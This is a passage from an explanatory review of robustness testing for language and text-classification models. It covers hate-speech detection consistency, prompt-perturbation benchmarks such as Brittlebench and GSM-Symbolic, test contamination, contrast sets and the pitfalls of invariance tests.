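Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the hateful and harmless classes equal weight. The small models in the last two rows, which a company might choose to save money, are still far behind. The texts have been public since 2020, so the newer models may have been trained on some of them, which may have raised their scores somewhat.

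The unequal treatment of groups has shrunk but not disappeared. Wang and Song compared models' verdicts on 325 hateful sentences, each in seven versions that differ only in the group they name. Hy4 Preview gave inconsistent verdicts on 10.5% of the sentences, DeepSeek on 6.2%, GLM on 2.2% and MiniMax on 0.9%. MiniMax was the most consistent of the four but had the lowest overall accuracy, so a tester couldn't have used accuracy to find the most consistent model. These percentages aren't comparable with CheckList's INV rates, because seven versions of each sentence give a model more chances to be inconsistent.

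Most of the inconsistency concerned women. Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same hate against other groups, and DeepSeek 4.4 points more often. The models also gave reasons for their verdicts. When Hy4 missed a sentence such as "I really can't stand women like you.", it usually called the sentence personal dislike or denied that it was aimed at a group. For the same words about another group, it tended to cite the group's protected status. These reasons may not be what drove the verdicts, but the inconsistency is visible in the verdicts alone.

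Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. One model also began to miss more hate against immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

Some of the remaining errors are probably disagreements about the definition of hate speech. All four models misclassified the same text 9.5 times as often as expected by chance, mainly when the text abused an individual. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as non-hateful because it isn't aimed at a protected group, but the models use a broader definition. A tester whose policy is equally broad wouldn't count these as errors.

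Counter speech stayed difficult for longer than the simpler tests did. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that three language models, including Llama 3, made most of their HateCheck errors on counter speech. The Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania describes a comparison of commercial moderation tools on 1.3 million generated sentences. In that comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in sentences that praised the group the slurs target.

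Results in English also don't carry over to other languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the templates to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese with the help of local experts. Models did worst on slang and also struggled with implicit hate and counter speech. Translation introduced errors too. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 texts, and about 17% failed because at least one speaker disagreed with the intended label or found the wording unnatural.

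A high score on HateCheck also does not reliably predict performance on real comments. On a collection from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.682 and the much smaller Decider 0.801, although GPT-6 Sol had scored higher on HateCheck. Real comments are messier and the people who label them disagree more, so part of GPT-6 Sol's low score may be due to the labels. Paschalides and colleagues also trained classifiers on single hate-speech data sets, and these lost up to 54 points when applied to another.

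## Failures found in general-purpose language models

Each model in the previous section did one task, taking in a text and returning a label or a phrase, and researchers often knew its training data. A general-purpose language model attempts whatever task its prompt describes. A typical test prompt contains an instruction, a question, the answer options and sometimes a few solved examples. Testers call a prompt few-shot if it includes solved examples and zero-shot if it doesn't.

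Rewording a prompt's instruction changes every test item in the same way, so testing 1,000 questions under one new instruction shows a lot about that instruction but little about how the model handles instructions in general. Editing the options of a multiple-choice question can change which one is correct. If the model writes its own answer, the tester has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, which caused many false alarms in the study by Cho and colleagues. The model may also have seen the benchmark in training, since most popular ones have been public for years. If it memorised a question, it may fail on an edited version for that reason alone.

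The main studies edit different parts of the prompt:

- *Brittlebench* edits the spelling, spacing and wording of questions, adds symbols at both ends, and adds material such as a persona.
- Kostić and colleagues replace words with synonyms or change the sentence structure.
- Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, misspell questions, replace answer options and change the requirements in instructions.
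- *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) changes the names and numbers in maths problems.
- Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, add typing errors and filler words such as "um".

### Fifteen edits on six exams

The Brittlebench researchers, from Meta and two universities, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. They applied fifteen kinds of edit to six multiple-choice benchmarks, ranging from school science to graduate-level questions. These are some of the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks with zero-shot prompts:

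| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Minor words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces at random points | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Five quotation marks at each end | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 |
| Free paraphrase by GPT-4o | −0.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The table shows which edits hurt each model, but it doesn't reliably show which model is most robust. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both commercial models had to reply with only a letter. The open-weight models probably reasoned before answering in these runs, since Qwen3 32B scored 81.5% on the unedited questions, compared with 54.8% in the paper's main results.

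The typing errors were also much denser than most people's. The rule gave each word a 50% chance of an error.

The abstract gives a maximum loss of 12% and the conclusion gives 21%, but the appendix includes a larger one. Qwen3 8B fell from 76.7% to 49.4% when the researchers added quotation marks to a few-shot prompt. Typical losses were much smaller. In the main results, the average loss over all the edits was 1.5 points for Claude, 4.0 for GPT-5 and between 1.1 and 2.8 for the open-weight models.

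Some of the extreme losses may come from answers that the scoring software could not read. With quotation marks and a few-shot prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%, while random guessing among four options would score about 25%. A model can score that far below chance if it stops answering in the required format.

### Did the edits keep the correct answer?

To check the edits, the researchers compared the embeddings of each question and its edited version. The average cosine similarity, excluding paraphrases, was 0.962. This is weak evidence that the edits preserved meaning, since rewrites that changed the meaning scored up to 0.9997 in Frias's test. The average can also be high when a minority of questions are spoiled, and those questions produce false alarms.

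The paper has better evidence for the four riskiest word-level edits: adding typing errors, deleting minor words, merging words and splitting words. Three experts compared 840 edited questions with their originals and judged whether the edit had removed anything needed for the answer. GPT-5 then judged 2,400 pairs and found only five questions, about 0.2%, that had lost something needed. Most of the failures involved words such as "greater than", or "of" and "to" in a statement about quantities.

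The paper gives a count of spoiled questions only for GPT-5's judgments, which agreed with the experts' 94% of the time. If GPT-5 accepted nearly everything, most of the other 6% must be questions that it accepted and the experts rejected. A 6% rate of spoiled questions would matter, since typing errors lowered Claude's score by only 4.3 points. The experts also saw each original beside its edited version, which makes a garbled question easier to understand.

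### What "half the variance" means

The paper also estimates how much of the variation in a model's results comes from phrasing. Each answer counts as 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the researchers split the variance of these values into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within questions

Variance in a model's results comes partly from some questions being harder than others and partly from the model getting the same question right in one version and wrong in another. Phrasing accounted for roughly half the total variance in most open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

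This does not mean that half the answers change. Suppose two models answer 100 questions in many versions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions always right | 80 | 40 |
| Questions right in half the versions | 20 | 20 |
| Questions always wrong | 0 | 40 |
| Total variance | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Variance within questions | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Share due to phrasing | 56% | 20% |

Both models answer 20 questions inconsistently, but the share is nearly three times as large for model A because it has no consistently wrong answers. The share is therefore a poor way to compare models with different accuracy. The researchers also call it an upper bound because they ran each version once, so any random change in an answer counts as an effect of phrasing.

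The share was over half on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers suggest that many models now know the material in these tests about equally well and differ mainly in robustness. For GPQA, guessing seems at least as likely an explanation, since a model that doesn't know the answer may pick a different option after any edit.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and model size

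Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models, from 270 million to about 235 billion parameters, on three benchmarks with different kinds of answer. In MMLU the model picks an option. In SQuAD it finds the answer in a Wikipedia passage, and in AMEGA it writes answers to 135 clinical questions, which another model marks against guidelines. The average losses were:

| Benchmark | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
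|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap, out of 100) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Replacing words with synonyms caused a statistically significant drop in MMLU accuracy for 22 of the 23 models. The researchers conclude that models depend more on surface wording than on grammar. But the synonym rule also rewrote MMLU's answer options. In the question about Maslow, it changed all four, including "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit", though these are names of theories and have no true synonyms. On SQuAD, where the instructions protected the answer in the passage, edits to wording and grammar did similar damage. The researchers report no human check of the edited questions, so an unknown part of the 7.72-point drop comes from spoiled items.

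They also found that larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, and concluded that size doesn't bring robustness. Most of this pattern probably arises because small models have few correct answers to lose. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so a fairer measure divides the loss by the points a model scored above 25%. For Google's Gemma 3 family, the measure hardly changes with size:

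| Model | Original accuracy | Loss with synonyms | Loss as a share of points above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |

In the Qwen3 family, the share fell from 24% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 16% for the largest, so the larger models were more robust. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less performance even without this correction.

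### How often rankings change

A buyer choosing between models may care more about whether the better model stays ahead than about a lost point. In Brittlebench, a single edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure covers all six models, though Tran describes it as a reversal between two. Six models make fifteen pairs, and a swap in any pair changes the ranking. If each pair had an independent 6.4% chance of swapping, the ranking would change 63% of the time.

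Some of the six models also had similar scores on the unedited questions, with Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B only two points apart. Claude scored nearly five points higher than GPT-5 on those questions, and its average stayed higher under all fifteen edits.

Kostić and colleagues measured changes in ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that swapped places is (1 − τ)/2:

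| Benchmark | τ, synonyms | Pairs swapped | τ, sentence structure | Pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 3.5% | 0.87 | 6.5% |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 5.5% | 0.87 | 6.5% |

Synonyms lowered scores the most on MMLU, but rankings were also most stable there because most of the stronger models lost similar amounts. At most about 16 of the 253 pairs of models swapped places, though the researchers call leaderboards brittle. Models with similar scores are most likely to swap, and buyers often choose between such models. GPT-4.1 Nano, for example, fell from eighth to twelfth on SQuAD.

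Neither study measured how much the rankings would change with a different sample of unedited questions. AMEGA has only 135 questions, so a different sample would probably change the order of closely matched models somewhat, even without edits.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Kodavali and Singh tested twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on both kinds of task. For the multiple-choice tasks, they used four benchmarks and misspelled 10%, 30% or 50% of the words in each question. On MMLU, accuracy fell as the misspellings increased, by up to 10.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. On GPQA they found no clear trend, which they attribute to the difficulty of the questions. Weak models also answer few GPQA questions correctly even without misspellings, so their accuracy has little room to fall.

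The researchers then edited the answer options. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" slightly raised most models' accuracy. Replacing the correct option with "None of these" lowered accuracy more than any other change on every benchmark except MUSR, a set of reasoning problems with few options, where accuracy rose. They noticed that models favoured such phrases when a question had only two or three options, whatever the other options were.

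Replacing the correct option with "None of these" changes the task, because the model now has to reject every remaining option instead of recognising the right one. "None of these" may also be the wrong label when a question asks for the best answer. For example, one GPQA question asks what is "most likely to be observed", and once the tester removes the most likely option, the next most likely is arguably correct.

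The writing test was based on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a response meets stated requirements. The requirements were changed and the checks updated to match. For example, a prompt that required "exactly two different responses" now required four. Performance fell by 2.85% on average, and it changed less for models trained to follow instructions than for their base versions.

These results can't show whether models are more robust when choosing an answer or writing one, because the edits differ too much. Misspelling a question should not change the answer, while asking for four responses instead of two is a new and possibly harder request. A fair comparison would apply the same edit to the same questions, with and without answer options.

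Brittlebench includes a small test on HumanEval, in which the model completes a Python function. Word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the errors into their code, as in "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)". But HumanEval normally joins the model's code to the function header in the prompt before running it, so if an edit split a name in that header, the code would have failed because of the test, whatever the model wrote.

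On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems with written solutions, the same edits affected the two models very differently. Adding symbols at both ends cut Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama's only from 53.8% to 49.2%. Adding material such as personas raised Llama's score to 65.6%.

### Did the model memorise the test?

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 85% to 77% after an edit to the test questions. The model may be able to answer questions on the material but make more errors when the wording is unfamiliar, in which case it should score about 85% on new questions written in the benchmark's usual style. Or it may have memorised some of the questions, in which case it should score about 77% on new ones. The size of the drop doesn't show which explanation is correct.

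GSM-Symbolic is the best-known attempt to use edits for this purpose. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. Nearly all of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as a sign that the models don't reason properly. Their test found the drop statistically significant for all but two models, but it treated the score on the 100 original problems as exact, when a score of 80 out of 100 has a margin of error of about eight points. When critics raised this, the researchers replied that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

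Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Their statistical model gave each template its own level of difficulty to account for the overlap between variants of one problem. Only 8 models then showed a significant change. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20, so the variants probably were harder for some models. The other 12 may have had drops too small to detect with 100 templates.

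They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. For each problem they calculated

γ = sum of log₁₀(n) over every whole number n in the text

so a problem that mentions 12 and 300 has γ = 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. After they allowed for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Five of the eight also lost the effect under all four of the other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program instead of a written calculation. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion parameters and are now old, but the lesson about matching the numbers applies to any test of this design.

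Changing the numbers and changing the wording test different explanations:

| If the model... | New numbers, same wording | New wording, same numbers |
|---|---|---|
| memorised the question | Accuracy falls | Accuracy may fall |
| is sensitive to wording | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| is weak at arithmetic | Accuracy falls if the numbers are larger | Little change |

In the top right cell, accuracy "may" fall but doesn't have to, because memorisation can survive a paraphrase. *Excess Separability* (2026) and *LogitTrace* (2025) both cite evidence that training on a reworded or translated question can still raise the score on the original. A small drop after paraphrasing is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the test. *Magenta* (2026) makes the same point about its own check, which used paraphrased problems from AIME 2026, an American mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B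 fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for questions that had appeared online and measured how much rewording questions lowered accuracy in each subject. Science and technical subjects had the most online exposure, and accuracy fell most in computer science and law. The pattern fits memorisation, but computer science and law also use terms with exact meanings, so a paraphrase can easily change the meaning of a question.

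Better designs control which test items the model has seen. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on data with test items inserted a known number of times, and standard models for comparison. As a hypothetical example, if rewording lowered the standard model's score by 4 points and the score of the model that saw the items by 11, memorisation would account for about 7 points of the larger drop and sensitivity to wording for 4. The standard model is needed because training on part of a test can also teach its format. On one Hubble task, the standard model scored near zero, while the models trained on inserted items got more than half right even on items they had never seen. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar design with the test set of MATH, a collection of competition problems.

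Few testers can train their own models, but they have cheaper options:

- They can apply the same edit to questions published before and after the model's training data ends. If the drop is equally large on the new questions, memorisation is unlikely to be the cause.
- They can change the numbers so that the answer changes, and count how often the model gives the old answer. An arithmetic mistake would rarely produce exactly that number.
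- They can add a statement that contradicts the rest of the problem. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) uses edits of this kind, for which the correct response is that no solution exists. A model that still gives the original answer may be reciting it, although it may also have overlooked the contradiction.

An abrupt collapse in accuracy is a less reliable sign of memorisation. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) proposes that accuracy on memorised text collapses after a tiny edit, while accuracy on understood text declines gradually. But even light typing errors can cause large drops without memorisation, because they change how the model splits words into tokens.

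### The strongest models of late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 on general benchmarks modified with this kind of edit. The HateCheck results for GPT-6 Sol come closest, but they cover only one task.

The closest tests are on slightly older models. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scientific tasks that take several turns. It introduced one perturbation at one turn and ran every condition three times. Any drop in accuracy reflects sensitivity to wording only to the extent that the perturbations left the correct answer unchanged.

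Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off and with it set to high, on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They put one typing error into 10% of the words:

| Model | Unedited | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

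Filler words such as "um" barely affected the four smaller open models the researchers tried them on, so these models weren't simply reacting to any change in the text.

Surprisingly, reasoning made GPT-5.4 more fragile. The researchers suggest that a longer chain of reasoning carries early misreadings further. The evidence is thin, since the two settings differ by only 23 of 400 questions on neighbouring-key errors. Brittlebench found a small effect in the opposite direction on a much larger sample, where letting Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning reduced its average loss on three word-level edits from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

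Some of GPT-5.4's failures are also false alarms, because the rules could alter digits, and a maths problem with 52 apples instead of 25 has a different answer. Swapped letters lowered GPT-5.4's score on GSM8K by 15 points without reasoning and 23 with it. In a sample of GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved before the edits, they failed 77% of the time when the edit changed a number and 33% otherwise. Brittlebench avoids this problem by keeping typing errors out of equations and other mathematical expressions. Altered digits can't explain all the failures, though. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, neighbouring-key errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 6 points without reasoning and 23 with it.

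## What a pass or a failure shows about robustness

People usually call a model robust if it keeps answering correctly when its input changes in ways that wouldn't trouble a human reader. A genuine failure proves that a model mishandles a particular input, but a pass proves much less, because a model can keep its answer after an edit for reasons unrelated to how well it reads.

### Passing by ignoring the input

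Suppose the energy supplier's model is broken and rates every complaint as low urgency. This is how it would do on some of the tests from the worked example:

| Test | Expectation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one street name with another | Urgency unchanged | 0% |
| Swap two adjacent letters | Urgency unchanged | 0% |
| Append "Everything is working again now" | Must not become more urgent | 0% |
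| Append "I can also smell gas" | High | 100% |
| "I can smell gas" on its own | High | 100% |

A model that always answers "low" passes every invariance test (INV), because its answer stays the same after any edit. It also passes a directional expectation test (DIR) that only forbids a change in one direction. To detect the problem, the tester needs items whose correct answer is not "low".

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, took a BERT model trained on film reviews and trained it further on only the INVs and DIRs from CheckList's sentiment tests. The model then labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews negative, although only 47% were negative. On the MFTs, which it hadn't seen, it labelled almost everything positive. The same training didn't ruin a model for detecting duplicate questions, probably because the DIRs for that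 task specify the correct answer.

Some of CheckList's directional expectation tests (DIRs) for sentiment were nearly impossible to fail. One test adds "I used to think" to a statement and requires that the model not become more confident. The model's average confidence was already 0.97, so it had almost no room to rise. These tests also use the model's confidence to measure how strong the sentiment is, but a model can be quite sure that a text is mildly positive.

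A model that always gives the same answer passes INV tests, but its low accuracy would expose it if the tester reports accuracy beside the INV results. A model that is accurate overall but ignores particular words is harder to spot. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues searched for changes to a question's meaning that left a model's answer the same and raised the probability it gave that answer.

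In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested whether GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash respond to changes in a programming problem's description. They edited 50 problems from the website LeetCode, up to ten times each, and ran the models' programs on the original problems' tests. When they deleted progressively more of the description but kept the function's name, 85% of the programs still passed, about as many as with the full text. By the standard of an invariance test (INV), this is excellent robustness, but the models may have recognised or memorised the problems. When the researchers instead swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", 46% of the programs still solved the original problem.

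The other 54% of programs didn't necessarily solve the new problem. The study counts a program as having adapted if it fails the old tests, but a program with an unrelated bug fails them too. Between 8% and 15% of programs failed even before any edit.

### Contrast sets

An invariance test (INV) needs to be paired with a test that requires the answer to change. CheckList's directional expectation tests (DIRs) can serve this purpose only when a rule can determine the new answer, which isn't possible for most texts.

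Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts edit test items by hand. The experts, often the people who had built the data set, made small changes that usually changed the correct answer too. In one sentence about a Colonel Collins, they replaced "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" with "before she was picked", which reverses the order of two events. They worked without looking at a model's answers, so that the edits wouldn't target one model's weaknesses. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

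Their main measure is consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. These are three of their ten data sets:

| Data set | Accuracy, original test set | Accuracy, edited items | Consistency | Edits per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1 |
| MATRES (order of events) | 73.2% | 63.3% | 40.6% | 1.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% | 4.8 |

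A model that always gave the same answer would score 0% on any set where the edit changes the label. Like worst-case accuracy, consistency tends to fall as the number of edits rises, so the 77.8% and 59.0% scores don't show that the film-review model is the more robust of the two.

A model might score lower on edited items because they are harder. To check, the researchers answered items they hadn't edited. They scored 94.3% on original film reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edits hardly affected human accuracy there. On Quoref, a reading test about who or what a phrase refers to, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so nearly half of the model's loss there may come from harder questions.

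Contrast sets take more work to make than rule-based perturbations but less than a new data set. Most edits took one to three minutes, which comes to roughly a week of one person's work for 1,000 items. The low scores have also persisted. Gupta and colleagues found that Flan-T5, a later model with 11 billion parameters, was still inconsistent on every data set they tried except film reviews.

### Training a model to ignore too much

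Developers sometimes respond to INV failures by training the model on edited texts with unchanged labels. This can teach it to ignore words that matter. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained models for natural language inference while randomly replacing words with synonyms. They then ran two searches against each model. One looked for synonyms that wrongly changed its answer, and the other for a single antonym that should have changed the answer but didn't. These are the results for RoBERTa:

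| Training | Accuracy | Synonym search succeeds | Antonym search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| With synonyms | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training with synonyms cut the failures it targeted by two thirds but made the model more likely to miss a reversal of meaning. BERT showed the same pattern, with the antonym search's success rate rising from 57.5% to 63.3%. An INV suite built from synonyms would have shown only the improvement.

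The last row shows the proposed remedy, a training method that pulls the model's internal representation of a text towards that of its synonym version and pushes it away from that of its antonym version. A model trained this way does better than a normally trained one on both searches but loses most of the gain on synonyms.

Some antonym "successes" are false alarms, because an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. The comparison between rows is therefore more reliable than the rates themselves. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar trade-off in image recognition. On images of handwritten digits, the models most robust to small changes disagreed most often with people about images edited to change the correct digit.

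When a repair lowers the INV failure rate, the tester should rerun the tests that require a new answer. If those tests now fail more often, the model has probably just become less responsive to changes in its input.

### Which rules belong in the average

An ordinary test set is a sample, so accuracy on tweets sent to airlines in one month estimates accuracy on other tweets of that kind. A suite of edit rules isn't a sample in this sense, because nobody has a list of all possible edits to draw from. It contains the edits its writers thought of. For example, Luz de Araujo and Roth point out that CheckList's sentiment suite tests whether changing a person's name affects the answer but has no such test for organisation names.

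Even a perfect score is evidence only about the kind of change tested. If a model passes all 500 tests that swap people's names, its true failure rate for that rule is probably below 0.6%. Passing 50,000 more would lower that limit but would give no information about swaps of organisations' names.

It also makes an average failure rate depend on how the tester groups the rules. Ribeiro and colleagues published failure rates for five INV rules on sentiment, and the averages below come from those figures:

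| How the average treats the five rules | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each rule counts equally | 6.8% | 15.1% | 14.3% |
| Place names and people's names count as one rule | 7.3% | 14.4% | 14.9% |
| The rule that adds links and user handles is left out | 6.1% | 15.6% | 11.7% |

Amazon's service looks more robust than Google's in the first row and less robust in the second. Both rows use the same predictions but group them differently, and neither grouping is wrong. Google did badly on names and Amazon on links, so the ranking depends on how much weight names get.

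One way to set the weights is to measure how often each kind of change occurs in practice. Suppose 30% of the supplier's complaints contain typing errors and 2% contain links. Model A fails 10% of the typing-error tests and 25% of the link tests, while model B fails 13% of both. Model B has the lower simple average failure rate, at 13% compared with 17.5%. But when the rates are weighted by how often the changes occur, model A would fail on about 3.5% of complaints because of typing errors or links, and model B on about 4.2%, so A is better for this supplier.

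Such weights make sense for typing errors and links because customers produce them, but not for a rule that swaps names. No customer changes the street name in a finished complaint, so there is no frequency to measure. The rule tests whether two customers with the same problem would get the same answer, and how much that matters is a question of policy.

A comparison is safest when it doesn't depend on how the rules are weighted. Microsoft's service had a lower failure rate than Google's and Amazon's on all five rules, so its average failure rate is lower under any weighting of them. It could still do worse on a sixth rule, but the tester can report a clear result for these five.

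Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness, warning that the three services' perfect results on sentences like "I am a black woman" show only that they are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests". Google's service passed those tests but had the highest failure rate when the rule replaced a person's name. The researchers didn't check whether particular groups' names did worse, so that failure doesn't prove the service is unfair, but it shows how little the pass had ruled out.

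### Invented errors and real ones

Most typing-error rules are guesses about how people type. *NoiseQA*, a study of question answering by Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), compared such a rule with real typing. The rule gave each word in a question a 25% chance of having one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard. For the real errors, three people retyped the same 1,190 questions without being able to see what they were typing. The study also compared questions spoken by a computer voice with questions spoken by people, using speech-recognition software to turn both into text.

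The losses below are averages over four models, in points of word overlap out of 100:

| Source of errors | Word error rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typing, rule | 23.9% | 11.1 points |
| Typing, people | 7.4% | 2.4 points |
| Speech, computer voice | 16.6% | 5.3 points |
| Speech, people | 30.7% | 13.9 points |

The typing rule overstated the problem more than fourfold and the computer voice understated it by more than half, so a tester can't assume that artificial errors exaggerate. Much of the difference comes from the number of errors. If the damage from the typing rule shrank in proportion to its error rate, the rule would lower the score by about 3.4 points at the human rate, fairly close to the 2.4 points lost with real typing.

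The artificial errors were better at ranking the models. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on clean questions (84.7 and 84.4), but RoBERTa did better with the typing rule, human typing and both kinds of speech. All four models ranked in the same order on artificial and real errors. This helps when choosing a model, but four models are too few to show that the two rankings will generally match.

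Even the "real" errors here were somewhat artificial, because the typists copied correct questions and so made typing slips but few mistakes from not knowing how to spell a word. Belinkov and Bisk concluded that their translation models could learn to cope with the kinds of error seen in training but didn't easily capture some features of human errors.

A rule can produce more realistic errors without anyone having to collect new ones for every test. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) describes noise in which the probability of each type of error comes from collections of real mistakes. The supplier could count each type of error in a few hundred complaints and set its rule to produce them at the same rates.

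There is also evidence that handling artificial typos and handling real ones are related skills. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) describes training models on text in which a rule left 60% of the words alone and damaged each of the rest in one of four ways. The models then coped better with human errors taken from Wikipedia corrections and corrected essays. A failure on artificial typos is therefore a reason to look for the same fault in real texts, but the failure rate doesn't carry over to them.

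### Rewording a template

The result of a template test can depend on how the template is worded. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, tested this on measures of bias. They started from seven templates that other researchers had used to test whether sentiment models score sentences about men and women differently. One was "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTIONAL STATE]." They wrote 40 rewordings, such as "[PERSON] is feeling [EMOTIONAL STATE] due to the situation", and had a small group of experts check them.

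For each template they tested whether a RoBERTa model gave significantly different scores to the male and female versions. Thirteen of the 40 rewordings led to a different conclusion from the original:

| Original template | Reworded template | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Male versions score higher | No significant difference | 9 |
| No significant difference | Male versions score higher | 3 |
| Male versions score higher | Female versions score higher | 1 |

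Only one of the 13 reversed the direction. The other 12 changed whether the result was significant, which a small shift in the scores can do. Of all 40 rewordings, 28 gave higher scores to men and one to women. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a single template, but a tester who used all 40 would reach a fairly stable conclusion about this model.

The other results were less stable. The researchers also measured which traits a model associates with men, using the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]." The model linked about 22% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%. The spread is so wide that any one of the three figures means almost nothing on its own.

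A score on templated sentences can also depend on how the templates are weighted. In a test of toxicity detection, one of five templates supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences. A measure of how unevenly the model missed toxic sentences about different groups was 1.22 with every sentence counted equally, but about 2.2 with every template counted equally. Testers should write several wordings for each test and report the result for each one, so that readers can see whether it depends on the phrasing.

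### Training on the tests

Luz de Araujo and Roth measured the effect of training on test suites, using CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They trained BERT models first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and test cases. They always scored the models on new test cases, and in some runs they also kept a whole test, capability or test type out of training and scored the model on that.

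Their score G combines accuracy on ordinary items (a) with the average pass rate on the suite (s):

G = 2as / (a + s)

G is low if either the pass rate on the suite or the accuracy on ordinary items is low. A model that passes 90% of the suite but gets only 4% of ordinary items right scores about 8.

| | No training on the suite | Same tests, new cases | Test left out | Capability left out | Test type left out |
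|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.9 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 71.9 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.7 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 75.3 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 | 62.9 |

Every model improved by about 20 points on the tests it was trained on. For sentiment, a good part of the gain carried over to tests, and even capabilities, that were left out of that training. Little of the gain carried over for duplicate questions, and almost none for reading comprehension, where the score on left-out capabilities fell below that of a model with no such training.

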